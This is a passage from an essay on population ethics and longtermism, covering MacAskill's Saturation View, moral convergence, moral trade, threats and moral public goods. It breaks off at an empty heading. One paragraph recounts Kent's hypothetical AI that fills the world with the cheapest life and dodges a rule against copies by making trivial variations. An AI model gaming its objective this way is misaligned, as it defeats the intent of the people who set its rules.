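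The scheme also leaves out some views it should include. Moorhouse and MacAskill set aside views on which value grows ever more slowly but has no limit, because they think these combine the problems of bounded and unbounded views. Suppose the value of *x* utopias is proportional to the logarithm of 1 + *x*. The common-sense utopia is then worth about 0.014 of a future with 10²² utopias, which is over a thousand times as much as the 0.001% gamble. An average galaxy full of utopias is worth 0.53 of that future, so it is mostly great. This view is still fanatical in principle, and it too becomes nearly linear when applied to a sufficiently full universe. But it can be fairly easygoing about what humanity adds without placing an upper limit on value.

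Every option has at least one consequence that sounds absurd, so showing that joint aggregation has one isn't enough to reject it. Its defender might accept scale tipping as a rare oddity, and deny that a theory of what humanity achieves must satisfy stochastic dominance for the universe as a whole. She would find it much harder to explain why a future with 40% of its stars in misery is nearly as good as one with none. Her opponent has to explain why we should accept a 99.999% chance of extinction rather than settle for the common-sense utopia.

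## Whether variety matters: the Saturation View

On nearly every theory of population ethics, including the bounded views described so far, a billion copies of one excellent life are worth as much as a billion different lives of the same quality. So on non-linear views as well as linear ones, a civilisation able to copy minds could do no better than to fill the universe with copies of the most efficient life. William MacAskill calls this the *monoculture problem*.

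In *The Saturation View*, a draft Forethought paper from April 2026, MacAskill proposed a theory that avoids this. The paper grew out of his work with the philosopher Christian Tarsney. MacAskill thinks the theory makes eutopia a very narrow target, even though it sets an upper limit on value, which might suggest an easygoing view.

### Why the uniform world wins

Suppose a world contains a painter with a wellbeing of 90, an explorer with 95 and a mathematician with 100. Two principles that most theories accept imply that three copies of the mathematician would be better:

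- *Pareto*: if two worlds contain the same people, and in one of them somebody is better off and nobody is worse off, that world is better.
- *Anonymity*: if two worlds have the same number of people at each level of wellbeing, they are equally good.

Raising the painter and the explorer to 100, while they remain a painter and an explorer, improves the world by Pareto. The improved world has three people at 100, as does a world with three copies of the mathematician, so by Anonymity the two worlds are equally good. The three copies are therefore better than the original trio. Total, average and critical-level theories all imply this, and an egalitarian has an extra reason to prefer the copies because they are equally well off.

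MacAskill keeps both principles only for comparisons that hold variety fixed. With this restriction, the first step of the proof still works, because the painter is still a painter, but the second step fails.

The physicist Adrian Kent had raised the problem earlier, in *Replication Ethics* (2017). He imagines scanning the brain of a dying woman, Alice, and running the rest of her life on a computer sealed off from the world. The programmers could run her life many times, or run the lives of many different patients once each. Copying Alice is cheaper because it takes only one scan. Kent finds it hard to escape the intuition that creating a billion identical Alices is less good than creating a billion different people, even though no Alice knows about the others.

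He then imagines handing the job to an AI. If its goal is to maximise the number of lives, it will find the life that is easiest to run and run it everywhere. If the programmers add a rule that identical lives don't count separately, it will probably make trivial variations on one life. They therefore also need a rule for near-copies, which requires a measure of how different two lives are. Kent shows why a theory of variety needs such a measure but doesn't supply one.

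MacAskill's main argument for valuing variety across lives starts from variety within a life. He thinks most people offered an enormously long life would choose many kinds of wonderful experience over endless repeats of the single best moment, even if they could never get bored. Some utilitarians hold that to judge a world impartially, you should imagine living every life in it. If they are right, the preference for variety should also apply across lives.

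Paolo Lammens, commenting on the forum post *The Saturation View* (MacAskill, 2026), thinks this counts variety twice. People enjoy variety, so their wellbeing already includes its benefit, and he sees nothing left for variety to add once wellbeing is held fixed. He also thinks nobody can really imagine a repeated experience that never gets dull. The suspicion of double counting is hard to dispel, because anyone who pictures the uniform world does so with a mind that gets bored.

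### How the theory works

MacAskill divides experiences into *types*, which differ in such things as mood, complexity and what the experience is about. How good an experience is for the person having it is not part of its type. Similar types lie close together and dissimilar ones far apart, so the types form a kind of landscape. He compares it to a colour wheel under an array of small lamps, where each experience sends current to the lamps above its own hue and its neighbours. The value of a world then comes from four steps:

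1. Each good experience adds *intensity* at its own type in proportion to its wellbeing, and usually less at nearby types. Beyond a certain distance it adds nothing.
2. At every point in the landscape, a concave function turns intensity into *illumination*. Each extra unit of intensity adds less than the one before, and illumination never quite reaches its limit.
3. The illumination of the whole landscape, with more weight on regions that can hold more value, gives the positive part of the world's value.
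4. Bad experiences get the same treatment, and their total counts against the world.

In symbols, with *s* running over the types:

*V* = Σ *C*(*s*) × φ(*I*⁺(*s*)) − Σ *C*(*s*) × φ(*I*⁻(*s*))

Here *I*⁺ and *I*⁻ are the intensities of good and bad experience at *s*, φ is the concave function, and *C*(*s*) is the most value that *s* can contribute. For a continuous landscape, the sums become integrals.

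Take three types that are too far apart to affect one another, such as enjoying music, friendship and discovery. Let each contribute at most 1, and let φ(*x*) be *x*/(*x* + 1), the function in the draft's own example:

| Music | Friendship | Discovery | Value of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0.999 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2.997 |

Three units of wellbeing spread over three types are worth more than a thousand units from music alone, because no amount of wellbeing from music is worth more than 1.

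Forethought's draft adds overlap between types. It has nine types in a three-by-three grid, and an experience splits its wellbeing equally between its own cell and every cell that touches it, including diagonally. The centre cell is an exception, for experiences that are barely good or barely bad. Suppose people have experiences worth 8 in one corner and 6 in the middle of a side next to it. The corner experiences add 2 to each of four cells, and the side experiences add 1 to each of six cells, including those four. Four cells then have an intensity of 3 and two have an intensity of 1, so illumination is 4 × 0.75 + 2 × 0.5 = 4. A bad experience of −4 in another corner gives four cells an intensity of 1, which subtracts 4 × 0.5 = 2, so the world is worth 2. A single repeated type reaches at most six cells, so a monoculture is always worth less than 6, while a varied world can approach 9.

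These functions bend quickly to keep the numbers simple. MacAskill prefers *soft saturation*, where value grows almost in proportion to wellbeing until the number of near-copies is huge. In a May 2026 post responding to comments, he stresses that a second blissful clone is worth almost as much as the first. A clone who sees a wall of a slightly different shade counts the same as an exact clone, so a civilisation gains nothing by making trivial changes to its copies.

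### Enormous populations and tiny probabilities

The total view's best-known problem is that it implies enough lives barely worth living would outweigh any population of excellent ones. Derek Parfit called this the *repugnant conclusion*. One argument for it has two steps. First, we make the excellent lives slightly better and add a vast number of people whose lives are barely worth living, which seems to make the world no worse. Then we give everyone the same wellbeing, at a level slightly above the previous average. That seems an improvement, but now every life is barely worth living.

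The levelling can make things worse on the Saturation View because it removes whole types of experience. In the nine-cell grid, barely good experiences all belong to the centre cell and add no value in the others, so even 10¹⁰⁰ of them are together worth less than 1. A large population of excellent lives is worth nearly 9.

All this relies on an assumption MacAskill calls *low-welfare confinement*, that barely good experiences can never cover as much of the landscape as better ones can. Lammens calls it wishful thinking, since barely good lives might be just as diverse as excellent ones. MacAskill replies that some experiences, such as creative insight or awe at the sublime, don't come in a barely good form. He also says that the landscape only has to represent variety worth having, so the fact that the conclusion is repugnant can help determine the landscape's shape. That second defence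 won't persuade anyone who was already willing to accept the conclusion.

A commenter on *The Saturation View: some responses*, the LessWrong copy of MacAskill's follow-up post, suggests that 10²⁰ sufficiently different lives barely worth living could still outweigh ten million excellent ones. This is probably right with soft saturation, because MacAskill's theory behaves much like the total view far below the limits. He needs only that *some* population of excellent lives can't be outweighed by any number of barely good ones.

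The limit on value also rules out fanaticism, as it does on other bounded views. The Saturation View also gives the woman with the devil's lottery tickets a reason to stop swapping, because at some point ten times as much happiness could come only from near-copies of experiences that already exist in abundance.

### Suffering that hardly counts

MacAskill has the most trouble with very bad worlds. If suffering saturates as happiness does, adding more of a common kind of suffering makes almost no difference. Suppose both saturate according to *x*/(*x* + 1), and one type of suffering already has an intensity of 999. Adding another 1,000 units lowers the world's value by only 0.0005. Adding a pleasure with an intensity of 0.001, unlike any the world already contains, raises it by almost 0.001. On this view, adding both is therefore better than adding neither.

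MacAskill calls this the *cheap suffering* problem and considers problems like it the strongest argument against his view. Tobias Häberli, another commenter on MacAskill's forum post, argues that torture is just as bad for the victim even if similar torture has happened before. A LessWrong reader worried that farmed animals might count for less on this view if their experiences are much alike. But with soft saturation, the number of farmed animals today is probably far too small for this to make a difference.

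The alternative is to let suffering add up without limit. MacAskill says a guaranteed billion galaxies of suffering could then be better than a billion billion galaxies of bliss with a minuscule chance of a large enough number of barely bad lives. He argues that every theory with a limit on badness has something like the cheap suffering problem once it ranks gambles by expected value. He would soften the problem by setting the limit at an astronomically large amount of badness.

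Some readers also denied that many kinds of torture are worse than one kind repeated, when the amount of suffering is the same. In May, MacAskill replied that his theory could treat all bad experiences as a single type, which would remove the odd preference for uniform torture. But if suffering still saturates, then once there is a lot of suffering of any kind, more suffering of even a very different kind would add little to the total badness.

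### A joyful future in one corner of the landscape

In the same post, MacAskill writes that if his view is roughly right, eutopia "really is a very narrow target". A future could contain only lives of utter joy, all very diverse, and still achieve a small fraction of the possible value because those lives occupy a small part of the landscape. His example is a civilisation with many kinds of human-like lives but no alien or AI-like ones.

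Suppose human-like experiences account for a tenth of the value the landscape can hold. A future containing only such experiences is then worth at most a tenth of the maximum, however many galaxies it fills. Its score depends on the benchmark. If the best feasible future achieves 80% of the maximum, the human-like future scores 0.125. If the luckiest future in ten thousand achieves only 20%, the human-like future scores 0.5, just enough to count as mostly great.

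This gives Yudkowsky's boredom example new support against Katja Grace, who doubted that a machine trained on human values would miss anything so large. On MacAskill's view, a future can go wrong without such a gap. People might pass on their love of novelty intact and still leave most of the landscape dark, because the novelty they look for is new music and new friends, not experiences no human could have. But the support is for Yudkowsky's conclusion more than for his diagnosis. He feared futures that depart from human values, whereas here the loss comes from staying too close to human lives. (He did count a wish for varied minds among human values, so he might not object.)

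How narrow the target is depends on the map, which nobody knows how to draw. For example, if human-like experiences fill a tenth of the landscape but hold 60% of its value, a purely human future can be mostly great. MacAskill leaves open whether anything independent of our moral judgements determines the map. For now, he treats its parts as "mathematical structures that generate the axiology we want", where an axiology is a theory of which outcomes are better.

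The Cosmos Institute objects that a theorist who fits the map to their own intuitions will get whatever results they want. MacAskill defends the approach by appealing to reflective equilibrium, the practice of adjusting principles and judgements until they fit together. That is a reasonable way to argue against a universe of copies, since many people feel strongly about it. But it gives much less support to the claim that eutopia is narrow, because hardly anyone has a considered judgement about what share of all valuable experience is human-like.

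Size can matter too. MacAskill suggests that a world close to the upper limit might need 10²⁴ different forms of life or experience, and in one illustration it takes 10³⁶ copies of a type to get halfway to that type's limit. These figures imply that getting halfway to the limit for every type takes about 10⁶⁰ experiences. If each of the hundred billion people in the common-sense utopia had one experience per second for a billion years, they would have about 3 × 10²⁷ in total. Even with perfect variety, their world would be worth about 3 × 10⁻³³ of the maximum. The 10⁴⁷ digital minds that the reachable stars might support could come close to the maximum in the same time.

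With those figures, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future is again better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. The theory avoids fanaticism in principle, but it still implies taking the gamble that makes linear views hard to accept. Lower limits would fix this, but would also make the value of ordinary lives depend more on how many similar ones exist elsewhere.

### Better for nobody

The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that moving from the uniform world to the varied one makes some people's lives worse and nobody's better.

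MacAskill first replies that the claim that variety matters is about the pattern of value in the world, and that a strict ban on such claims would also rule out any value in art, knowledge or nature beyond what they do for people. This is true, though someone who thinks only wellbeing matters will welcome the ban. His second reply is that if you choose a varied life over endless repeats of your best moment, you are worse off at most moments than you could have been, but your life as a whole is richer.

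The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a person who chooses a varied life gets to live all of it, while nobody lives all the lives in a varied universe. MacAskill suggests that all beings might, morally speaking, be parts of one collective person, but few people who find Thornley's objection compelling will accept this.

Another reader asked whether the view favours inequality. If a billion people have similar, fairly good lives, it might be better to give spare resources to one tycoon than to share them out, because no one yet lives a tycoon's life. MacAskill accepts that this can happen, but only if the tycoon's life differs in kind and not just in how well it goes. If variety stays the same, inequality is never an improvement.

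The monoculture problem might also be smaller than MacAskill thinks. A commenter on his May post argued that if relationships are good in themselves and require people who differ, a universe filled with copies of one happy person would lack that good. The smallest thing worth copying would then be a community. The commenter did not think that repeating an improved Earth would be obviously worse than creating a more varied universe.

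### What already exists elsewhere

Häberli considers the view's dependence on distant strangers its worst feature. If enough similar people exist elsewhere, a deep and happy life here adds almost nothing, and we may never be able to find out whether they exist. With the function *x*/(*x* + 1), one unit of a new type of experience adds 0.5. If aliens have already brought that type to an intensity of 99, the same unit adds about 0.0001.

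MacAskill answers that only similar experiences affect one another's value. If two populations have experiences in separate parts of the landscape, their values add up, so aliens with very different minds would make no difference to what we should do. He also finds it natural that what we should do depends somewhat on what else has existed. If there had already been trillions of perfect replicas of ancient Egypt, it would seem better to create something new. Häberli grants that this dependence is milder than in rival theories. But critics reject the total view because of what it implies about enormous populations, so he thinks it fair to judge the Saturation View by what it implies about them too.

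A crowded universe could even bring back the monoculture, through the effect of large background populations that Tarsney and Thomas described. Suppose other civilisations have already filled every part of the landscape of experiences to the same high level. Each unit of wellbeing that humanity adds would then be worth about the same whichever kind of experience it came from, so the best use of our resources would again be to copy the single most efficient experience.

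The problem is worse in an infinite universe. The commenter on MacAskill's May post who suggested copying whole communities also points out that if such a universe is varied enough, every possible type of experience occurs infinitely many times. Every region is then full, so nothing anyone does can make the world better. The April draft had already conceded that this "may well be the world we live in". The total view also has a problem here, because adding a finite amount to an infinite sum leaves it unchanged.

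MacAskill leans towards measuring intensity with *hyperreal* numbers, which include infinitely large and infinitely small quantities. One more happy life would then improve a full region by an infinitely small amount, enough to break a tie. But in ordinary numbers, extinction and the best feasible future would still have the same score, so there would be no range between them in which to place a common-sense utopia.

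## Whether society would find a narrow target

A narrow target can still be a likely one. Almost no ways of shaping metal produce a machine that flies, yet powered flight is common because engineers set out to achieve it. Only a tiny fraction of possible genomes code for wings, but natural selection produced flight in animals more than once, without anyone aiming for it.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill's sequel to *No Easy Eutopia*, considers three ways in which society might reach a mostly-great future even if few futures are that good. Most people might come to hold the correct moral view and act on it. A minority might do so and trade with everyone else. Or a great future might be a by-product of other aims. (Anyone who doubts that there are correct moral views can substitute the view she would hold after ideal reflection.)

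MacAskill used to think that, if humanity survives, the expected value of the future is less than 1% of what it could be. Arguments like these raised his estimate to close to 10%, and further analysis lowered it to between 5% and 10%. A mostly-great future is worth at least half of what the future could be, so even an expected value of 10% implies at most a 20% chance of a mostly-great future, setting aside futures worse than extinction.

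### Whether most people would converge

For most people to steer society to a narrow target, a correct moral view has to spread widely and move them to act. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, report that a surprising number of people expect this to happen. Some even think a single world ruler would have a good chance of bringing about a near-best future, which would require the ruler to work out what is best and come to want it.

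One reason to hope that society would find a narrow target is that nearly everyone already wants health, wealth and freedom. Many apparent moral disputes are also really about facts. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. But people may agree on health and wealth because these are useful for almost any goal, and the agreement may end once people can design minds. A hedonist might then aim for undifferentiated bliss with hardly any desires left to fulfil, in which a desire theorist would see little value.

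Some agreement also comes from pressure to conform. The Mormon church defended polygamy until the US government pressed it to stop. In 1890 its president announced a revelation against it, and most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy.

Moral progress is another reason for hope. Attitudes to slavery, women and democracy have improved greatly, and most undemocratic governments now pretend to be democratic. But people who judge the past by their own values would see progress even if values had merely drifted. *Convergence and Compromise* compares this to watching a sunset, when the glints on the waves seem to point straight at the viewer, an image it borrows from the writer Douglas Hofstadter.

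The trend might also have causes that won't last. Liberal values may have spread because they suit an economy that depends on human labour, which advanced AI could replace. It also isn't clear that values are converging. The two authors cite a 2024 study by Jackson and Medvedev, which they have not vetted. The study found that the gap between Western countries and the rest of the world on questions such as divorce and homosexuality grew over 40 years.

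On some views, society has also regressed, since factory farming didn't exist in 1900. Much past progress came when mistreated people protested and organised. Chickens can't do that, and neither can digital minds designed never to complain.

All this makes past progress a poor guide, but it doesn't show that further reflection would drive people apart.

### What more reflection would do

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that people's views seem close together partly because people have reflected so little. Two walkers who leave the same spot are still near each other after ten metres, but after 100 miles they could be very far apart.

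"Eutopia and Its Fragility" models reflection as a random walk. In one dimension, with steps of typical length 1, two people who each take a million random steps end up about 1,400 steps apart. If each step also closes 1% of a person's distance from the truth, the two stay only about 10 steps apart, however long they reflect. So even a weak pull towards the truth can overcome a lot of drift, although 10 steps may still be too far if the target is very narrow.

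A reader of the summary by MacAskill and Moorhouse made a similar case for optimism. Most people may never look for moral truth, but a few do, and their small, steady influence could change the views of the rest over many generations. Moorhouse replied that this requires the better views to be more persuasive, and that bad views might spread more easily. The reader thought the argument held even if truth and persuasiveness were unrelated, because the people seeking the truth would still move society somewhat towards it.

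Advanced AI could greatly strengthen that push. Bostrom has compared our most celebrated philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs, because they can barely do philosophy. AI might reason about ethics better than any human, and could let each person simulate, billions of times, what she would conclude after millions of years of thought.

People disagree about whether AI will be good enough at philosophy. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, one commenter warned that training AI requires plentiful data or quick feedback, which philosophy lacks, so AI might get better at persuading people than at finding the truth. Someone replied that philosophy requires only thought, not slow experiments, and that AI systems have been fairly good at it so far.

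Even excellent advice might change little. Politicians usually choose advisers who share their worldview, and people might similarly ask AI to reason only within their religion or ideology. Someone choosing a birthday present for her partner may suspect that, after endless reflection, she would conclude she should spend the money on strangers, and still buy the present. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that he thinks the most likely failure is that people accept the moral arguments and do nothing, as many now do with the arguments for vegetarianism.

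### Whether wealth would make people generous

A civilisation with far more wealth might find it easier to act on its ideals, because selfish wants are usually satisfied sooner than altruistic ones. Suppose someone's satisfaction is √*x* + 0.001*y*, where *x* is what she spends on herself and *y* is what she gives away, both in dollars. She spends her first $250,000 on herself, because until then another dollar spent on herself satisfies her more than a dollar given away. If she had a billion dollars, she would give away the remaining 99.975%.

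Real billionaires don't appear to give nearly all their extra wealth to altruistic causes. They own about $16 trillion, and Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that they give away around $50 billion a year, or 6% of the income they would earn at a 5% return. This somewhat understates their generosity, because they reinvest most of that income, and giving may make up 20% to 50% of what they spend.

Selfish wants may also have no natural limit. People might collect galaxies, or want more monuments than their rivals have. Patient altruists could gradually come to own more than people who prefer to spend now, but so could patient ideologues with mistaken views.

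### With and without moral facts

Moorhouse and MacAskill's main argument against widespread convergence covers both possible answers to whether there are objective moral facts.

*Moral realism* holds that there are moral truths. If so, these truths could lead people to agree, but they might be strange and unwelcome. Some realists think that believing an act is wrong necessarily gives a person some motive to avoid it. In that case, people may avoid learning truths that would require them to give up too much. Others think a person can believe an act is wrong and not care, so everyone could learn the truth and ignore it.

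*Anti-realism* is the view that there are no objective moral facts. An anti-realist might aim instead for whatever she would want after reflecting in the way she thinks best, but other people would start with different intuitions and reflect in different ways. Even classical utilitarians could disagree about which pleasures are best, and Moorhouse and MacAskill compare their chance of agreement with that of two people picking the same needle out of an astronomical haystack.

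Some readers replied that after reflection they would want other people, especially people like themselves, to get what those people want. Moorhouse and MacAskill answer that a person could change so much by then that making this prediction is like a six-year-old expecting to be best friends with a classmate forever.

The argument is stronger against anti-realists, but only if their reflective views are fussy, meaning that they count only a narrow range of futures as close to the best. A liberal who thinks many different futures would be close to the best doesn't need others to aim for the same one. If moral realism is true, much depends on how strange the moral truth is and how strongly it motivates people. MacAskill takes seriously the idea that some experiences might convince anyone who has them that those experiences are good. If so, humans, aliens and AIs might all come to agree.

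Moorhouse and MacAskill think it less likely that humans would converge with one another but not with aliens or AIs, because the preferences humans share are too vague to lead them to the same narrow target. This weakens the hope that keeping humans in charge will be enough to reach that target.

MacAskill is very uncertain whether people's views of the good would converge. He told 80,000 Hours that large parts of humanity might converge, or all 8 billion people might end up with different views. If nothing else stops people from acting on a shared view, someone who gives widespread convergence a one-in-four chance should expect the future to achieve at least 12.5% of its potential, which is above MacAskill's estimate.

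### Trading with people who want something else

MacAskill thinks trade offers the best chance of reaching a narrow target. A minority with the correct view might be enough, and Moorhouse and MacAskill consider minorities as small as one person in a million, or about 8,000 people today. For example, a millionaire who loves coins bearing Julius Caesar's portrait could buy most of them with a tiny share of the world's wealth, because most owners care about them less than he does. *Moral trade* applies the same idea to things people want for moral reasons.

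Suppose "homebodies" control 90% of every galaxy and utilitarians control the other 10%. For the homebodies, 99.9% of the future's value depends on how much of the Milky Way they run, and the rest depends on their share of the other 20 billion galaxies. The utilitarians value every galaxy equally. In the table, each group rates the outcome from 0 to 1:

| Deal | Homebodies | Utilitarians |
|---|---|---|
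| No trade | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Homebodies get the Milky Way, utilitarians get everything else | 0.999 | Almost 1 |
| Homebodies get the Milky Way and nearly 90% of everything else | 0.9999 | Just over 0.10 |

Both groups prefer either deal to no trade. If the homebodies drive a hard bargain, though, the utilitarians gain almost nothing. One standard solution to bargaining problems, from the mathematician John Nash, maximises the product of the two sides' gains. It would give the utilitarians every distant galaxy, because the homebodies would barely miss them. But real bargaining might not work this way.

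Groups could also trade because they differ in patience or attitude to risk, or because they want different things from the same resources. People who care only about bliss and people who care only about wisdom might together create a society that is both blissful and wise. AI could help by finding good deals and making contracts that nobody can break.

Trade is much less useful between groups whose views are all linear. MacAskill imagines two kinds of utilitarian who disagree about which experiences are best. If each controls half the resources and thinks the other's favourite experiences are worth a tenth as much as its own, then without trade each rates the outcome at 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55. They gain from a compromise only if some hybrid life is worth more than 0.55 on both views. MacAskill doubts such hybrids are common, because he expects the best experiences to be far better than nearby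 ones. Groups with similar values can have the least to trade. Two religions that both prize worship but follow different gods might have less to trade with each other than with environmentalists.

So if the correct view is linear, the outcome depends heavily on how many resources its supporters start with compared with other linear groups. Moorhouse and MacAskill guess that if one person in *N* is altruistic, altruists will make up about 10 in *N* of the people with linear preferences of any kind. If everyone with linear preferences together ends up with nearly all distant resources, and they divide them in proportion to their numbers, altruists need to be at least one person in 20 to control half. That half would all go to the correct view only if every altruist held it.

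Societies can also block good trades, for example if a majority bans whatever a minority values most. The timing of the bargain matters too. Today, most people might accept a comfortable life and leave the galaxies to others, but once they are rich enough, galaxies may be the only thing they still want.

### Why concentrated power makes trade less useful

If few people hold power, there may be nobody among them who holds the correct view and will bargain for it. A reader of the summary pointed out that a small group drawn at random could also contain an unusually large share of people with the correct view, so concentrating power makes the outcome more variable but not worse on average. But with trade, a small share of power can secure much more than a small share of the value, so the extra variation does make the outcome worse on average.

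Suppose 1% of people hold the correct view, and trade makes the future's value equal to the square root of their share of power. If power is spread evenly, the value is √0.01, or 0.1. A single ruler drawn at random has a 1% chance of holding the correct view, so the expected value is 0.01. The reader noted that, in practice, people who seek power probably have worse values than average, which strengthens the case for spreading power.

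### Threats

A system that lets people bargain over what they value may also let them threaten what others value. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she could threaten to mistreat many animals unless he gives her resources. MacAskill calls this his biggest worry about a future of widely shared power and trade. For instance, if people who care about animals began paying factory farms to close, someone might plan a farm with terrible conditions just to be paid not to open it.

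Carrying out threats can destroy a much larger share of the future's value than the share of resources it uses. Suppose 1% of all resources go to carrying out threats that produce the worst things possible, and the other 99% go to producing the best. If bads and goods weigh equally, the future is worth 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. If bads weigh 100 times as much, it is worth 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, slightly worse than extinction. MacAskill personally thinks that bads like suffering should get about 4 to 10 times the weight of goods like happiness. At those weights, carrying out threats would have to use about 5% to 10% of resources to push an otherwise ideal future below 0.5.

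Separate aggregation is far more sensitive to bads, because bads produced with a few stars' worth of resources can ruin a vast future. Even if nobody carries out a threat, people with the correct view could lose most of their resources by giving in to threats, especially if their principles stop them from making threats of their own.

Laws against blackmail might help, but it is hard to say exactly what they should forbid. It isn't illegal for Bob to tell Alice that he'll be sad unless she gives him money, even if that would distress her.

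If society could prevent such threats, Moorhouse and MacAskill think trade would produce a mostly-great future on all but linear views. If a small but meaningful share of resources goes to carrying out threats, they expect a mostly-great future only if value has an upper limit, people aggregate goods and bads jointly, and bads don't weigh much more than goods. On their account, preventing threats could therefore matter as much as enabling trade.

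### If nobody aims at the good

Adam Smith wrote that we owe our dinner to the self-interest of the butcher, the brewer and the baker rather than their benevolence. Most people have sought wealth for themselves and their families, and the whole world has become much richer. Perhaps a great future could also come about through people pursuing their own interests.

For that to be more than a coincidence, what people want for themselves has to match what is best overall very closely. In the earlier lognormal example with σ = 1, the benchmark use of resources is 41 times as good as the median use. Suppose that people choose a use at the 99.99th percentile for their own interests, and that the logarithms of personal and overall value follow a joint normal distribution. That use typically achieves 16% of the benchmark for overall value if the correlation is 0.5, 33% if it is 0.7, and 69% if it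 is 0.9. Reaching half the benchmark requires a correlation of at least about 0.81.

There are good reasons to expect a weaker match. People have little selfish reason to create happy strangers, and they may create servants whose lives have little value. The best experiences might also be so alien that no human could have them and remain the same person, in which case someone acting purely from self-interest would have no reason to produce them.

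People can also produce valuable things as means to other ends. Nearly any ambitious project requires knowledge and engineering, which may be good in themselves. But people who want something only as a means usually stop when they have enough. For example, someone who reads to be well informed will own fewer books than someone who wants to own as many as possible.

### Goods that everyone values a little

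Self-interested people may do better if they can commit to acting together. In *Moral public goods*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano imagines a kingdom with a thousand nobles and a million peasants. Each noble earns as much as 10,000 peasants and cares about himself as much as about all the peasants combined. Welfare depends on the logarithm of income, so a dollar does 10,000 times as much good for a peasant as for a noble. But a noble cares a million times less about any one peasant than about himself, so giving a dollar to a peasant is worth only a hundredth as much to him as keeping it.

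If all thousand nobles give a dollar, however, each values the combined gifts at a thousand times that hundredth, or ten times what his own dollar was worth to him. Every noble therefore prefers a tax on all nobles to voluntary gifts. Each noble's ideal tax rate is about 45%, which would cut his income from 10,000 times a peasant's original income to 5,500 times, and raise each peasant's income to five and a half times what it was. Christiano calls redistribution in such a case a *moral public good*, because people want it for moral reasons and benefit from it whoever pays.

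One commenter on *Moral public goods* doubted that most donors want a world without poverty, arguing that they would try harder to coordinate if they did. The commenter later acknowledged that such efforts exist, including the World Bank and an international target for foreign aid.

In Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor apply the idea to distant galaxies. In their example, a million people each own a galaxy and can fill it with simulated copies of themselves or with something everyone values, such as flourishing civilisations. Each person values her own copies a thousand times as much as the shared good and doesn't care about other people's copies. If they act separately, they all make copies of themselves. If they all commit to the shared good, each person gets a million times as much of something she values a thousandth as much, so she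 is a thousand times better off by her own standards. By comparison, two groups with linear views could at best double their value through a hybrid.

A second example adds basic needs. Ten billion people share $100 trillion equally, and each person's satisfaction is

√*x* + 0.025*y* + (5 × 10⁻¹²)*g*

where *x* is what she spends on basics, *y* is what she spends on copies of herself, and *g* is what everyone together spends on the shared good. A dollar spent on copies gives her five billion times as much satisfaction as a dollar spent on the shared good. But if everyone matches her dollar, the shared good receives ten billion dollars and gives her twice as much satisfaction as copies would.

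| Who decides | Basics | Copies | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person owns everything | $400 | Almost $100 trillion | $0 |
| Everyone decides alone | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| Everyone commits together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

Each person's satisfaction is 260 when everyone decides alone and 505 when everyone commits. But someone who spends only on herself while everyone else pays gets about 755. So everyone prefers the joint commitment to no commitment, but would most like to be the only person who doesn't pay.

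Davidson and colleagues doubt that voluntary contracts can solve this problem. A contract that requires everyone's signature fails if one person refuses. If it requires only 90% of people to sign, each person can hope that enough others will sign without her. With 100 million people and benefits of $900 for every dollar each pays, their formula gives such a contract about a 0.1% chance of succeeding (the paper says 0.001%). At $90,000 per dollar, the chance is about 99%. People might even alter their own minds to stop valuing the shared good, so that nobody asks them to pay for it.

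For this reason, they favour distributing power widely under governments that can levy taxes to fund what people vote for. Without coordination, spreading wealth widely can even reduce spending on shared goods, because people satisfy their own wants first.

The three also consider coordination with beings too far away to communicate with. Under *evidential decision theory*, you should choose the action you would be most pleased to learn you had taken. If similar minds elsewhere tend to choose as you do, contributing to a shared good is evidence that they contribute too. You can't expect to benefit from their contributions while withholding your own, because your refusal would be evidence that they also refuse. This reasoning could lead even a dictator to contribute, but only one who accepts a disputed decision theory and believes the distant minds are similar enough.

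The gains also depend on what people want. If people spend a fixed share of their money on moral causes, as many seem to do now, they won't spend more on those causes even if supporting them becomes a billion times cheaper. Some shared goods might also be worthless or harmful, such as excessive punishment of wrongdoers. And people may prefer to cooperate with a smaller group. A nationalist who values her nation's good 100 times as much as a good that everyone shares would rather join a billion fellow nationals than all ten billion people, because a dollar from each of the billion, spent on her nation's good, would be worth ten times as much to her as a dollar from each of the ten billion, spent on the good that everyone shares.

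### Reasonable optimists

Moral public goods make widespread generosity less important, since even rather selfish people might agree to devote most of their resources to a shared aim. Having enough people who care at least a little about the right aim matters more. Convergence would still help, but no one would need to be motivated mainly by the good.

In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse describes several coherent views under which the future could still be great. Someone might not know what is valuable but trust the processes that guide society to discover it. Someone else might expect those processes to resemble their own ideal reflection closely enough. He thinks these views may be less tenable than they first appear, but "not totally doomed".

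People whose values are easily satisfied have the strongest case, because a small share of resources is enough for them as long as nobody fills the rest of the universe with things they find repugnant. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest giving these views such a share, since everyone else would give up very little.

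## Whether early mistakes would last

A society that misses a narrow target at first might have billions of years to correct the mistake. Suppose a mistake halves the value of everything people do, and their descendants correct it after a thousand years. If civilisation lasts a billion years at a steady size, the mistake reduces the total value by 0.00005%, compared with 50% if nobody ever corrects it. Even a thousand-year delay in settling space would lose little value, because the reachable universe shrinks slowly.

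In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill argues that several events likely to happen within our lifetimes could have effects that last about as long as civilisation does. Many people instead expect the effects of today's choices to "wash out", so that after some date they make no predictable difference to how well things go. MacAskill expects the variance in the future's value to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover. That would reduce the standard deviation by only 18%, so even on his estimate, most of what matters would still be undecided in 2100.

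MacAskill prefers a definition of lock-in from *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023). A feature of the world is locked in at a certain time if its long-run form was notably uncertain before then and is much less uncertain afterwards. Although the term suggests a state that nobody can leave, this definition also covers rulers who could change society but never will.

### How one generation could control the rest

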